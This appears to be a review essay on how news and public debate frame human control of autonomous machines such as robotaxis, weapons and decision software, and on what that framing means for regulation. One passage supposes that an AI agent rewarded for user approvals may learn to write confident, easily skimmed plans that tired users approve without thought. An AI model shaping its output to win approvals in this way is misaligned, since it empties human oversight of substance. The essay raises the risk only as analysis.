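# How media and public debate frame human control of autonomous machines, and what this does to regulation

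## What framing is, and what people mean by human control of a machine

Autonomous machines carry out some part of a task without a person directing each step. They include weapons that can select and attack targets, driverless cars, and programs that decide on loans or benefit claims. Most people have never operated one and know them from news reports, campaigns and advertisements, which rely on a few short phrases such as "killer robot", "self-driving" and "human in the loop". Each phrase suggests how much control a person has over the machine.

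Governments are writing rules for the same machines, so it matters whether those implications are right. A common complaint is that journalists and campaigners simplify, the public comes to believe the simple version, and legislators then write rules that don't fit the real machines. The opposite view is that the short phrases identify what citizens need to settle, such as who is responsible for a death, and that engineering detail mostly gets in the way. Testing either view requires some vocabulary from communication research, such as "frame", and from control engineering, such as "loop".

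### Frames

The communication scholar Entman (1993) wrote in *Framing* that a text frames something by selecting certain parts of reality and making them "more salient", meaning more noticeable, meaningful or memorable to the audience. The selection favours a particular definition of the problem, a cause, a moral verdict and a remedy, though a text need not supply all four. Entman's example was American news about foreign affairs during the Cold War. A civil war abroad was the problem, communist rebels were the cause, the verdict was that they were guilty of atheistic aggression, and the remedy was American support for the other side.

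A car crash shows the same thing on a smaller scale. On the morning of 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo taxi hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She reported minor injuries. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) says that the pedestrian "suddenly entered the roadway" from behind a tall SUV, and that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her. According to the company's model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. Waymo therefore presents the crash as a demonstration of its safety benefit.

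The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, gave a different account in the notice that opened its investigation, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026). It said the collision happened within two blocks of a school at drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. NHTSA wanted to know whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" in those surroundings.

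The two accounts do not contradict each other. Waymo presents the problem as a child's sudden movement and judges that the software did better than a person would have, without mentioning the school. NHTSA presents the problem as a car near a school, names too little caution as a possible cause, and plans to examine how the system behaves in school zones. It does not mention the braking. This emphasis is unsurprising, since such a notice is meant to set out what investigators will look into. Preliminary findings from the federal crash investigators, in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), could support either account. The car was doing 17 mph where the limit was 25, about 40 feet past the end of a stretch where the limit was 15.

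News reports often include both versions but still favour one. Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026) included Waymo's defence and a police statement that the child had entered the road outside a crosswalk, but its headline left these out and mentioned the child, the school and the investigation. Entman thought reporters often mistake including a few opposing facts for giving a second frame equal prominence.

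A frame is also different from a mistake. After a crash in Los Angeles on 26 July 2026, the local outlet MyNewsLA ran the headline *Waymo Critically Injures Driver in Crash* (2026), but the only critically injured person in its article had been inside the Waymo. By Waymo's account, reported in ABC7's *Woman critically injured in 2-car crash involving Waymo vehicle in Southern California* (2026), another car had hit a pedestrian and then swerved into the robotaxi. The Machine Record's *A car that had struck a pedestrian on Venice Boulevard*, an entry in a register of robot incidents, summarises the company's crash report to NHTSA in the same way. If that is what happened, MyNewsLA's headline is wrong about who hit whom. ABC7's headline is accurate but still a frame, because it names only one of the two cars, the Waymo.

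### Wording, content and attention

In the best-known framing experiment, as Entman retells it, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. Seventy-two percent chose the option with a certain outcome when it meant that 200 people "will be saved", but only 22 percent chose it when it meant that 400 people "will die". Researchers call this equivalence framing, because the facts are identical and only the wording differs. The two Santa Monica accounts are examples of emphasis framing, which gives readers different facts.

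Most framing in news about machines is emphasis framing, which makes its effects harder to interpret. Brauner, Glawe and Ziefle (2026), in *Media Framing Moderates Risk-Benefit Perceptions and Value Tradeoffs in Human-Robot Collaboration*, gave 1,151 people in Germany one of six mock newspaper articles about factory robots that work beside people. Readers easily noticed the slant, but it affected their opinion of such robots much less. On average, they rated the robots' overall value at 60.0 percent of the scale after a positive article and 56.8 percent after a negative one. The articles also made opposite factual claims, with one positive article predicting 30 percent fewer serious injuries and its negative counterpart predicting 30 percent more. A reader who grew warier after the negative article may therefore have been responding sensibly to the predicted injuries.

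Scheufele and Tewksbury (2007) warned in *Framing, Agenda Setting, and Priming* that if any difference in content counts as a frame, the word covers most of persuasion and explains little. Cacciatore, Scheufele and Iyengar later made the same criticism of the field as a whole. With autonomous machines, an article that calls a weapon a "killer robot" may change minds through the phrase or through what it reports about the weapon, and researchers can tell which only by holding one of them fixed.

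Framing also differs from agenda-setting, which concerks how much attention an issue gets. Scheufele and Tewksbury describe agenda-setting as affecting whether people think about an issue, and framing as affecting how they think about it. The original agenda-setting study was McCombs and Shaw's *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972). During the 1968 presidential campaign, they asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, to name the main issues. They then measured how much space and airtime the news sources serving the town gave to each issue. For major news items, the correlation between the coverage and the voters' answers was .967. McCombs and Shaw quote the political scientist Bernard Cohen's remark that the press often fails to tell readers what to think but is "stunningly successful in telling its readers what to think about". They also said that their correlations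 did not prove an effect. The coverage reflected, to a considerable degree, what the candidates chose to talk about.

The difference between how much coverage an issue gets and how that coverage frames it matters for regulation. Suppose a run of robotaxi crashes fills the news for a month and a state legislature holds hearings. The volume of coverage alone could explain the hearings, regardless of the wording. To attribute an effect to framing, a researcher would have to show that the wording affected what went into a resulting bill.

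### Where the loop comes from

The "loop" in "human in the loop" comes from engineering, where a control loop has a sensor, a controller and an actuator. In a home heating system, for example, a thermometer measures the room's temperature, a controller compares the reading with the temperature someone has set, and a switch turns the boiler on or off. The thermometer then registers the resulting change, and the cycle starts again.

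Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) recount in *Humanwashing* that the engineer Thomas Sheridan and his co-authors distinguished two ways for a person to control such a system. In direct teleoperation, the person steers the machine from a distance, movement by movement. In supervisory control, the machine runs its own loop of sensing and acting, and the person monitors it and reprograms it when needed. Someone who sets the heating to 20 degrees and goes to bed is a supervisory controller in this sense. Sheridan's diagram shows the machine's loop connected to a longer one that runs through a person. Wilson and colleagues call that person "in the loop", although in the terms now common in debates about weapons, the person would often be "on the loop".

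That vocabulary has three positions, and the heating system can occupy all of them.

- **In the loop.** The room gets cold and the controller sends a request to the owner's phone. The boiler stays off until the owner taps "yes".
- **On the loop.** The boiler starts by itself. The phone shows that it is running, and the owner can switch it off.
- **Out of the loop.** The owner is on a plane without a signal. The boiler starts, and nobody can approve or stop that particular start.

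If the person does nothing, a machine with a human "in the loop" waits, while one with a human "on the loop" goes ahead. A person can go from "on" to "out of the loop" without any change to the machine, as happened here when the owner lost the signal. Having too little time can have the same effect. An owner has hours to notice that a boiler is running, but someone watching a weapon that fires within seconds may have no real chance to press the stop button. People still have influence when they are "out of the loop", since someone installed the boiler and someone chose the 20 degrees.

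Many writers use "human in the loop" far more loosely. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies it to people who give feedback, check output, make decisions or label data. The paper traces the phrase to three traditions. In aviation, the human is there to prevent harm; in the debate on autonomous weapons, the human is there to authorise serious actions; and in machine learning, the human's responses help train the model. A company could therefore truthfully say that its software has a human in the loop because people labelled the training data, even if nobody approves any of the software's decisions. "Human oversight", the term in the EU's AI Act, covers both monitoring a system and being able to override or stop it, so it fits both "in the loop" and "on the loop" arrangements.

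A second ambiguity is whether being "in the loop" means having information or having control. A colleague who promises to keep someone "in the loop" is promising to share news, without expecting the person to act on it. Wilson and colleagues separate this information loop from the control loop, and regard the whole metaphor as a bad fit for decision software. An official can be inside the control loop but mostly outside the information loop, for example when they have to sign off every decision but see only a score and a name.

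A person can also have both the authority and the information and still fail to use them. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence shows that it is wrong. A driver shows this bias by following the navigation system past a clearly visible "road closed" sign when they could have steered away. Mitchell and colleagues list it beside two related problems. One is anchoring, where people agree with a machine more readily if they see its answer before forming their own. The other is the "out-of-the-loop" performance problem, where someone who has only been watching loses track of the situation and is poorly prepared to take over. Here "out of the loop" describes the person's awareness, and the same person may still have full authority to stop the machine.

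### Autonomy belongs to functions

A machine can be autonomous in some functions and not in others. Even a boiler lights itself but does not choose the target temperature. A military drone might steer itself to an area and search for vehicles, but have a human in the loop for firing, so that it waits for an operator's approval before it shoots. A drone that a pilot flies by hand could in principle select targets and fire at them by itself. The usual definition of an autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention, regardless of whether it steers itself.

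The Santa Monica taxi was a mixed case too. Nobody was in the car, and it braked without human input. NTSB reports that after the collision, a Waymo employee in Novi, Michigan, called 911 and later gave the car directions for moving to the kerb. NTSB calls this remote assistance, meaning information or advice from a person elsewhere. Waymo states that "we called 911" and that the vehicle "moved to the side of the road", but does not mention the employee's directions. "Driverless" fairly describes the car when it hit the girl, but the word leaves out the employee in Michigan, who would matter a good deal to anyone drafting a rule about staffing or response times.

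### The claim in four links

The complaint about simple phrases and bad laws is really a chain of four claims:

1. News coverage describes autonomous machines in simple frames.
2. Those frames change what the public thinks.
3. Public opinion, or the coverage itself, changes the law.
4. The resulting law does not fit how the machines are designed.

The complaint is right as stated only if all four claims are true. The first and last could be true while the middle two are false. News coverage would then be crude and laws clumsy, but the laws would be clumsy for reasons unrelated to the coverage, such as lobbying or a late-night compromise.

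Content analysis can test the first link. Researchers draw a sample of articles and code them by fixed rules, ideally with several coders whose agreement they measure. Frequent use of "killer robot" in headlines supports the link only weakly, because reporters may still explain in the article exactly which functions the weapon performs alone. Entman objected to coders who "tote up" positive and negative statements as though a lead paragraph and a passing remark mattered equally. If reporters routinely stated who can stop the machine and when, that would count against the link.

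The natural test of the second link is an experiment that randomly assigns people different descriptions of the same machine. Entman also points out that a frame in a text may not influence readers, because they bring their own ideas to it. A null result in a large sample would weaken the claim, and so would an effect that disappears once people hear the other side, as they usually do in a public controversy. Scheufele and Tewksbury describe a study which found that after the attacks of 11 September 2001, audiences combined parts of the "war" and "crime" frames rather than adopting either one whole. A positive result would show only that wording can change survey answers, possibly for just a few minutes.

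The third link is the hardest to establish. Statistics can show whether laws follow bursts of coverage, but, as in the Chapel Hill study, the influence may run the other way. Politicians make news, so a bill in preparation may produce the coverage that seems to have caused it. Drafting records and interviews with the people who wrote the text are better evidence, although officials may prefer to remember that experts guided them. If a clause was already in a draft before the phrase became popular, that would be strong evidence against media influence on that clause.

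Testing the fourth link means comparing the law with a description of the machine. A statute that requires "a human in the loop" without saying for which function, or what power the human has to stop it, would support the charge, while one that defines its terms function by function would not. But a rule that no existing product satisfies may be what legislators intended, because they sometimes want machines built differently. To show a misfit, a critic has to state the law's purpose and show that its wording fails to achieve it, for example by allowing a design the drafters meant to forbid.

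## What the phrase "human in the loop" leaves out: conceptual analyses

If a bank uses software to score loan applications and an employee clicks "confirm" before each refusal goes out, the bank can truthfully say it has a human in the loop. Wilson and colleagues argue that an applicant learns almost nothing from this, because the phrase comes from a kind of machine that works quite differently.

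### No loop in a loan decision

The argument starts from the difference between an information loop, in which people share news, and a control loop, which runs a machine. Only the control loop is literally a loop, because its sensors pick up the result of each instruction and so return the path to its starting point.

Decision software has no such return path. The bank's program combines an applicant's income, address and repayment history from several sources into a score. The employee then confirms the decision, as one step in a linear process that ends with a letter to the applicant. The decision is not routinely sent back to the sources of the data.

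Wilson and colleagues conclude that the phrase "human in the loop" reassures people without describing anything. It suggests the control of an operator who watches a remote-controlled arm move and corrects it, but a bank employee in the loop may have seen only a score. Because the phrase doesn't refer to any definite arrangement, a company can use it without committing to one. Wilson and colleagues call this humanwashing, by analogy with greenwashing, where companies advertise their products as kinder to the environment than they are. They also point out that the EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, since withdrawn, excluded systems in which a human played a role, which gave companies a reason to mention a human without saying more.

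The missing return path is a weaker objection than it looks, because few people who say "in the loop" are picturing a circuit, just as people still "dial" phone numbers without using a dial. The rule "An employee must approve every refusal" would be clear and useful even if no information ever came back. But the missing path still matters in practice. A homeowner who sets the thermostat wrongly soon has a cold room, whereas a bank employee who wrongly refuses a loan never finds out that the applicant would have repaid it, and so has little chance to learn which of the software's scores to distrust.

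The objection to vagueness is stronger. Wilson and colleagues quote a typical definition of "human in the loop", which asks for human input in the decision process "at some level", a condition that almost any level would meet. They suggest asking whether the human is involved during training or when the system makes decisions, what effect the human has on those decisions, and whether there is evidence of that effect. If there is no evident effect, they would call the claim humanwashing. A bank that had excellent reviewers but had never measured their effect would probably fail this test, which seems fair because the bank is making the claim.

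### Three traditions in one phrase

Part of the vagueness comes from the phrase's history. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) traces it to a 1965 review for NASA, which divided control systems into those with a human in the loop and those without. DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, thinks this division worked well enough for simple machines. Since then, people working in each of the three traditions that Mitchell and colleagues identify have wanted something different from the human.

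In aviation, the main worry is that a pilot who no longer knows what the aircraft is doing can't rescue it. In the debate on autonomous weapons, the main worry is whether a human has authority over the use of force. The campaign group Human Rights Watch, in a 2012 report that DiNapoli quotes, defined human-in-the-loop weapons as robots that can select targets and deliver force "only with a human command". In machine learning, someone who labels pictures for a system doesn't need to understand the whole system or be able to stop it.

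Mitchell and colleagues argue that AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks, now combine all three roles. When an agent asks its user to approve an action, it relies on the user to prevent harm and authorise the step, and the developer may use the answer for further training. These roles can conflict. Tired users approve quickly, and if training treats each approval as a success, the agent may come to produce confident, easily skimmed plans that users approve without much thought. Mitchell and colleagues describe this as a risk and have not measured it.

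Here the user's click feeds back into the agent's later behaviour. Wilson and colleagues allow for this exception, though they think systems that learn interactively from their users are far from ready for consequential decisions. They add that learning loops are not designed to provide oversight. Because of the approval problem, even a real loop with a human in it could make oversight worse.

### Gates and switches

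In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) propose asking what the human causes instead of where the human is. To do this, one first names a decision process and then asks what it would do without the person.

- **Constitutive involvement.** Without the person's contribution, the process cannot produce an effective decision. The person is a gate. Baum and Laux reserve "human in the loop" for this.
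- **Corrective involvement.** By default the process produces decisions without the person, but the person can prevent, change or override them. The person is a switch, and "on the loop".

On this account the bank's employee is a gate, even if inattentive, because no refusal goes out without the employee's click. If refusals went out automatically after an hour unless the employee objected, the employee would be a switch. A well-known scale of automation places these arrangements at levels 5 and 6, as if the second were just slightly more automated. Baum and Laux think this hides a difference in kind. An employee who fell asleep would hold up every refusal as a gate but none as a switch, which supports their view.

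Corrective involvement can happen at different times. A person may watch live and step in, or read the logs each week and adjust how the system handles future cases. Baum and Laux also include anticipatory involvement, in which a person sets limits in advance and can revise them later. Only the person watching live can stop a decision as it is being made.

Their example is a car that asks the driver to confirm each lane change, chooses its own route unless the driver overrides it, and brakes in an emergency faster than anyone could intervene. The driver is a gate for lane changes and a switch for the route, but can at most adjust the sensitivity of the emergency braking beforehand. Whether this car has a human in the loop therefore depends on which function is meant.

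Calling the braking "on the loop" stretches the term, and most writers on weapons would say the driver is out of the loop. If setting limits in advance counts as involvement, almost any design choice might count too. Baum and Laux try to prevent this by requiring that the limits be meant for a particular use of the system, and that someone can inspect how it behaves and revise them. This works reasonably well for a car that brakes thousands of times, but a weapon's first mistake may kill someone before the limits can be revised.

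*Metis AI* (2026) uses the same words the opposite way. There, "human in the loop" means that the AI does the substantive work and a person reviews it, a role the paper calls supervisory. It keeps "constitutive" for people who do the task themselves with the AI's help. The bank's employee would therefore count as constitutive under one paper's definitions and supervisory under the other's.

A gate does not guarantee judgement either. Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term "Human on the Loop"* (2021) describes Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 had to decide whether to report an incoming nuclear attack. He had about 30 minutes, knew the limits of the warning system and correctly concluded that it had malfunctioned. DiNapoli contrasts this with C-RAM, a US Army gun that shoots down rockets and mortar rounds. A former operator said that the human "just presses the button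 that gives the authorization", with very little time to react. Both people are gates if nothing happens without them, but only Petrov had time to think. Baum and Laux acknowledge that someone who rubber-stamps every output is in the loop without providing oversight, and say that a well-prepared person with a switch may protect people better.

People also want humans in the loop for different reasons. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists nine roles, including correcting errors, stopping the system in an emergency, slowing it down, taking legal responsibility and simply keeping a job. DiNapoli objects that a "warm body" employed only to keep a job is as much in the loop as someone who corrects errors.

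A person whose role is to take responsibility can become what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone, someone who takes the blame for a failure they had little control over. DiNapoli's example is the destroyer USS John S. McCain, which collided with a tanker near Singapore in 2017, killing ten sailors. The Navy blamed the crew in its first report and charged the captain with homicide. Federal accident investigators later found that the design of the ship's touch-screen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) likewise warns that human-in-the-loop arrangements often fail for reasons outside the human's control, and that the law should avoid making scapegoats. Focusing on the person at the controls tends to leave out the people who designed them.

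### Three weapons, two loops

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Horowitz (2025) discusses several weapons while correcting what the article calls myths about Pentagon policy. Horowitz worked in the office that rewrote that policy and wants the US military to adopt more autonomy. Of the three weapons described below, one is in service and two are imagined.

The Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun, has protected US Navy ships from missiles and aircraft since 1980. Normally a person controls it directly. If more threats arrive than a person can track, the operator can switch it to automatic mode, in which it selects targets and times its fire by itself. A commander has already authorised its use to protect the ship, and the operator decides when to switch modes. Horowitz does not discuss stopping the gun, but DiNapoli quotes an earlier paper in which Paul Scharre and Horowitz write that the people in charge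 of such defensive systems may be too slow to prevent a wrong engagement, but can shut the system down before it makes more.

Horowitz imagines a fight between aircraft in a place where radio links don't work. A commander has authorised force, and an operator launches a missile that nobody can override afterwards. The missile then turns on its AI seeker, looks for a target with image-recognition software, and flies into what it finds.

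The US Air Force is developing uncrewed aircraft to fly alongside crewed fighters, with a human pilot overseeing any use of force. Horowitz imagines a second generation that a commander sends to attack enemy bombers. These aircraft identify the bombers and launch missiles at them without further human approval. Horowitz does not say whether anyone could call them back. A person might be able to cancel the rest of the mission over a working radio link. Without one, the commander could not cancel it after take-off, though the aircraft might already have instructions to turn back.

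Whether a human is in the loop depends on which decision the loop contains.

| Weapon | Decision to use the weapon | Attack on a particular target |
|---|---|---|
| Phalanx in automatic mode | In the loop | On the loop, often too slow to stop the current shot |
| Missile with an AI seeker | In the loop | Out of the loop after launch |
| Second-generation wingman | In the loop | On the loop with a radio link, otherwise out |

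A general could therefore say that all three have a human in the loop, and a campaigner that none does, even if they agreed on the facts. This happens in practice. Frank Kendall, then Air Force Secretary, described the pilot of the crewed aircraft as "calling plays" for the uncrewed ones. DiNapoli notes that Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former head of NATO, considers a human out of the loop if they only give the initial order.

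Military writers often mean yet another loop. Marra and McNeil (2013), in *Understanding "The Loop"*, took the debate on drones to be about the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting that the fighter pilot John Boyd described. But they had pointed out a year earlier that a machine may go through that cycle hundreds or thousands of times in one mission. A person could be in the loop for only one of those decisions.

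Ordinary missiles raise the same problem. Providence's *How Much Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons Is Necessary* (2024) uses the example of the AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile that entered service in 1991. The pilot finds an aircraft on radar, establishes that it is hostile and fires. The missile later switches on its own radar and calculates how to intercept the target. The pilot is in the loop for the decision to fire but does not steer the missile.

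Horowitz compares an imagined missile with the AMRAAM (AIM-120) and says the difference is that the imagined missile's seeker is smarter. That may understate the change. A pilot who fires an AMRAAM has already judged a particular aircraft to be hostile. Horowitz's missile looks for a target after launch, so unless the operator picked out the aircraft beforehand, the missile selects what to destroy. "In the loop" describes both launches equally well, so the phrase hides this change in who or what selects the target.

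Horowitz would drop the language of loops and say instead that a human is always responsible for the use of force. This is clearer, but it is true of all three weapons and would be true of almost any other. A commander who released a thousand wingmen over a country for a month would also be responsible. The three weapons differ in how much a single human decision covers, which neither "in the loop" nor "responsible" describes. Launching the missile commits one weapon to one attack. Switching the Phalanx to automatic covers whatever approaches one ship until someone switches it back. Sending out the wingmen could cover many attacks over a large area, some of them hours later.

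### The case for saying it simply

Defenders of short phrases can accept these criticisms and still reply that the critics have mistaken a principle for a specification. Queen's University's *Human-in-the-Loop Is Not a Technical Detail. It's an Ethical Position* calls keeping humans in the loop a moral decision, a way of insisting that efficiency does not replace accountability. On this view, the phrase marks the difference between people answering for grave decisions and nobody answering for them. Voters can remember it and hold a minister to it, which they could hardly do with a table of functions and override times. It also gives legislators a starting point. Just Tech's *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age* describes it as a core regulatory concept in US proposals on workplace software, intended partly to secure public trust.

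In *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"*, Crootof (2016) suggests that the vagueness of "meaningful human control", the phrase that campaigners and diplomats prefer, may be its strength. Governments find it easier to agree first on a vague principle, such as everyone's right to life, and to argue afterwards about what it requires. A flexible term can also cover technology not yet invented. Human Rights Watch wants a treaty to contain a general duty to maintain meaningful human control over the use of force, partly because such a duty could close loopholes in the more specific rules.

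Law often relies on vague standards. Courts ask whether a driver took reasonable care, a standard that no statute spells out in full. Over many cases, people learn what it requires on an icy road or outside a school. DiNapoli compares meaningful human control to this standard. The laws of war also contain vague duties, such as the duty to take "all feasible precautions".

The comparison with "reasonable" works better for "meaningful human control" than for "human in the loop". A court applying "reasonable" has to look at how the driver behaved. "Meaningful" could require a similar inquiry, because a lawyer can ask whether an operator with two seconds and a blurred image had meaningful control. "Human in the loop" has no such qualifier, so a court only has to establish that a human was in the loop. DiNapoli is therefore consistent in rejecting "human in the loop" for lacking any threshold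 of quality while defending "meaningful human control" despite its vagueness.

Even a good vague standard needs someone with the authority to settle what it means. Courts do this for reasonable care when they decide injury cases, but the UN talks on autonomous weapons have no equivalent. Holland Michel (2026), in *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons*, complains that after more than a dozen years, "meaningful" still implies a hand on the trigger to some and an engineer's earlier programming to others. Holland Michel proposes "mindful" instead, meaning that the user is present, conscious and undistracted. That at least describes a state of mind, but an attentive operator who could not stop the missile would still meet the standard.

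Defenders of the term can answer that government practice will gradually define it, as it has other vague terms in the laws of war, but the resulting definition may not be the one campaigners want. DiNapoli compares four definitions of meaningful human control, three of which require that someone be able to intervene. DiNapoli rejects this requirement, partly because existing weapons don't meet it, and asks only that a human be able to understand and shape the system's outcomes. This can include rigorous testing before use. Horowitz's missile would fail the three stricter definitions after launch but might well pass DiNapoli's. Crootof proposes that no reading of the phrase may weaken existing protections for civilians, which rules out some perverse readings but doesn't decide whether a person must approve each attack.

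A bill now in the US House of Representatives would have the Pentagon ensure "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for intentionally lethal uses of autonomous weapons. Approval means that a person must agree before the weapon attacks, while oversight may mean only that a person can stop it. Because of the "or", a weapon that attacks unless someone stops it could qualify. In *Human Judgment at Machine Speed* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), Eric Wesley, a retired US Army general, and Aaron Poynton, who runs a defence technology company, discuss the bill and welcome this flexibility, since they fear that a rigid demand for approval in the final second could lead to deaths. But the bill would let the Pentagon, whose weapons it is meant to restrain, choose between two very different rules.

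Another weakness of the political argument for simplicity is that short phrases can be precise. "A person must approve every target" is six words long, specifies which decision needs human approval, and would be easy for voters to remember. But it would forbid the Phalanx in automatic mode, and by the count DiNapoli cites, at least 30 countries use defensive systems with some autonomy. An exception for shooting down incoming weapons, which the House bill already contains, would remove much of this problem and still fit in a sentence. Vagueness mainly helps governments agree, because each can interpret the words its own way. With a precise rule, they would have to say openly whether they want to allow the missile and the wingman.

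## How the news describes autonomous machines: content analyses

Content analysis uses fixed rules for choosing and coding articles. These rules are meant to prevent people from picking only the examples that suit their view of journalists, such as a bad headline to show that they oversimplify or a careful article to defend them.

### How a content analysis works

Brantner and Saurwein (2021), in *Covering Technology Risks and Responsibility*, applied the method to Austrian news from 1991 to 2018. They searched an archive of the main Austrian news media for the German words for robots, algorithms, AI and automation, and drew 1,500 articles at random from the 45,034 results. They then removed irrelevant articles, such as a report on ski jumpers "automating" their jumps, and articles that mentioned automation only in passing, which left 1,176.

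Next they wrote a coding scheme, a list of questions with rules for answering them. The questions covered which technology an article was about, how positive the article was, which of 21 risks it mentioned, and who held whom responsible for a problem or its solution. They took some of the categories from earlier research and added others after reading 200 of the articles.

A project assistant coded the articles, and Brantner recoded 60 of them to test whether the answers depended on who was reading. The two agreed in 93 to 100 percent of cases, depending on the question.

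Percentages like these can make coders look more reliable than they are. If two people ticked "mentions an operator" at random for 5 percent of the articles, without reading any, they would still agree on about 90 percent of them (0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905), because both would usually leave the box empty. Researchers therefore often report Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 − D₀/Dₑ, where D₀ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. Random coding would score about 0, and perfect agreement would score 1. Brantner and Saurwein's scores ranged from 0.85 to 1.

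Austrian coverage was fairly favorable. About 44 percent of the articles were positive or fairly positive about automation, and 17 percent were negative or fairly negative. Coverage of robots was the most favorable and coverage of algorithms the least. Sixty-one percent of the articles on algorithms mentioned some risk, compared with 32 percent of those on robots.

Thirty-five percent of the articles on algorithms included a claim about who was responsible for a problem or ought to fix it, compared with 7 percent of the articles on robots. Part of the gap may reflect what the robots were doing, since a story about a robot that mows lawns raises few questions about responsibility. But if robot stories were mainly about machines that had escaped human control, one would expect them to include such claims more often than stories about algorithms.

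### Robots and algorithms

A similar divide appears in the English-language press. Crépel and Cardon (2022), in *Robots vs algorithmes*, collected 29,342 articles on AI and algorithms published from 2015 to 2019 by 47 American and British news outlets. To select only the critical articles, they labelled headlines by hand and trained a program to find similar ones. "Robots put jobs at risk" counted as critical, while "Need a lawyer? There's an algorithm for that" did not. This left 2,091 articles, about 7 percent of the total.

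Software then mapped which terms appeared together in the same sentences and grouped them into 23 themes. The five largest covered about three quarters of the critical articles:

| Theme | Share of critical articles |
|---|---|
| Web algorithms, such as Facebook's news feed | 22% |
| The future of AI | 18% |
| Job automation | 14% |
| Killer robots | 11% |
| Facial recognition | 10% |

Self-driving cars were a much smaller theme, with at most 4 percent.

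Crépel and Cardon distinguish two kinds of news writing about AI, which they call prophecy and critique. Prophecy was about machines with bodies and apparent wills of their own, including weapons, cars and sex robots. The victims were "humans" or "humankind", the typical verbs were "destroy" and "enslave", and the dates were vague, as in "the next 50 years". *Mapping AI issues in media through NLP methods*, a companion paper, describes prophecy as concerned with our ability to control such machines. Critique was about programs already in use. Its victims were particular groups, such as women, children or black patients, and the articles discussed bias, privacy and lawsuits "this week" or "this month".

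Crépel and Cardon place 53 percent of the critical articles on the robot side and 47 percent on the algorithm side. They deliberately cut the map into two parts of similar size to compare the vocabulary, so the split does not show that the press divides its worries almost equally. The shares of the individual themes are more informative. Killer robots account for 11 percent of the 2,091 articles, which is about 230 articles in five years, or roughly one per outlet per year. The true number must be higher, because the search terms did not include "robot" or "drone" and the program looked only for critical headlines, but the topic still did not saturate the news.

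Crépel and Cardon think the difference between prophecy and critique has political consequences. A critic of Facebook's news feed can name a company, a victim and a law, whereas a threat to all humanity at some unknown date leaves nobody in particular to regulate. Their argument fits the articles on the future of AI well, such as one that warned of an "immortal dictator", but it fits the articles on weapons less well. The prominent terms on the robot side also include "ban", "petition" and "human oversight", and the organisations include the Pentagon and Human Rights Watch. A petition to ban a type of weapon is an ordinary political demand, even when the headline is frightening.

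### Mostly helpful, sometimes frightening

Studies that cover more than criticism also find that alarm is a minority theme. In *Where exactly between utopia and dystopia*, Cools, Van Gorp and Opgenhaffen (2022) read 1,039 articles on AI and automation published in the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* between 1985 and 2020. They marked passages about causes, consequences, solutions and moral judgements, then grouped these into ten frames without using a predefined list. The three most prominent were "Helping hand", which presents the machine as a tool that assists people; "Shortcoming", which presents it as something that makes mistakes and needs human support; and "Conflict", which presents it as a source of struggle, for instance when a company uses unreliable technology to cut costs.

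The frightening frames were "Kasparov syndrome", in which machines may come to outclass people, and "Frankenstein's monster", in which people have already lost control. It is unclear how distinct the two frames are. Cools and colleagues illustrate the first with technology that puts people in a parcel department out of work, and the second with a machine that will take over jobs. They do not report how often two coders agreed, so another reader might well have sorted the same articles differently. They show the totals for each frame only in a chart.

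Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype*, do report agreement among their three coders, with alphas generally above 0.80. They examined 208 articles from the same two newspapers and the *Wall Street Journal*, published between July 2021 and June 2022, before ChatGPT's release. The coverage was generally cautious and focused more on everyday uses and present effects than on the distant future. It was more positive when the only people discussing a product were its developers or sellers. A reporter's choice of sources may therefore affect the tone of a story as much as the wording does.

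*An Alien in the Newsroom* (2024), a University of Málaga study of ten newspapers in five countries, counted 273 headlines on AI in the six months before ChatGPT's launch and 1,409 in the six months after. The researchers also built an index of "AI anxiety", their term for the feeling that AI is an alien force independent of people. The index rose by 61 percent in regional newspapers and fell by 7 percent in national ones. This difference should be treated with caution, because the features that make up the index are not very consistent with one another (a reliability score of 0.587, where researchers usually want at least 0.7).

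*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) has the widest geographical range of these studies. It covers 42,853 English-language articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. The researchers used a language model, GPT-4o, to identify the negative effects mentioned in the articles and sort them into categories. The model found such effects in 16,312 articles, and one article could count towards several categories.

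| Type of harm | Share of the 16,312 articles |
|---|---|
| Societal, such as lost jobs and political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, such as privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as relying too much on AI | 14.2% |
| Content safety, such as abusive images | 8.3% |
| Existential, including loss of control over AI | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

Two people who coded a test set of 1,060 harms agreed almost perfectly, with an alpha of 0.97, but the model agreed with them much less. Allaham and colleagues therefore kept only the six of twelve categories in which the model found at least 70 percent of the cases the people had found. The six they dropped include the one for AI governance and the one for safety and performance failures, which are where one would expect to find a robotaxi crash or an inattentive supervisor.

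The press therefore does not mainly present autonomous machines as monsters. But the complaint about media and law starts with a different claim, that coverage is simple. An article about a helpful hospital robot can leave out its operator just as easily as an article about a killer robot.

### Who can stop the machine?

To test that charge, a researcher would need to know how often articles mention who is operating a machine, whether anyone has to approve its actions, and whether anyone can stop it. Five of the studies examine something similar, but none of them measures this.

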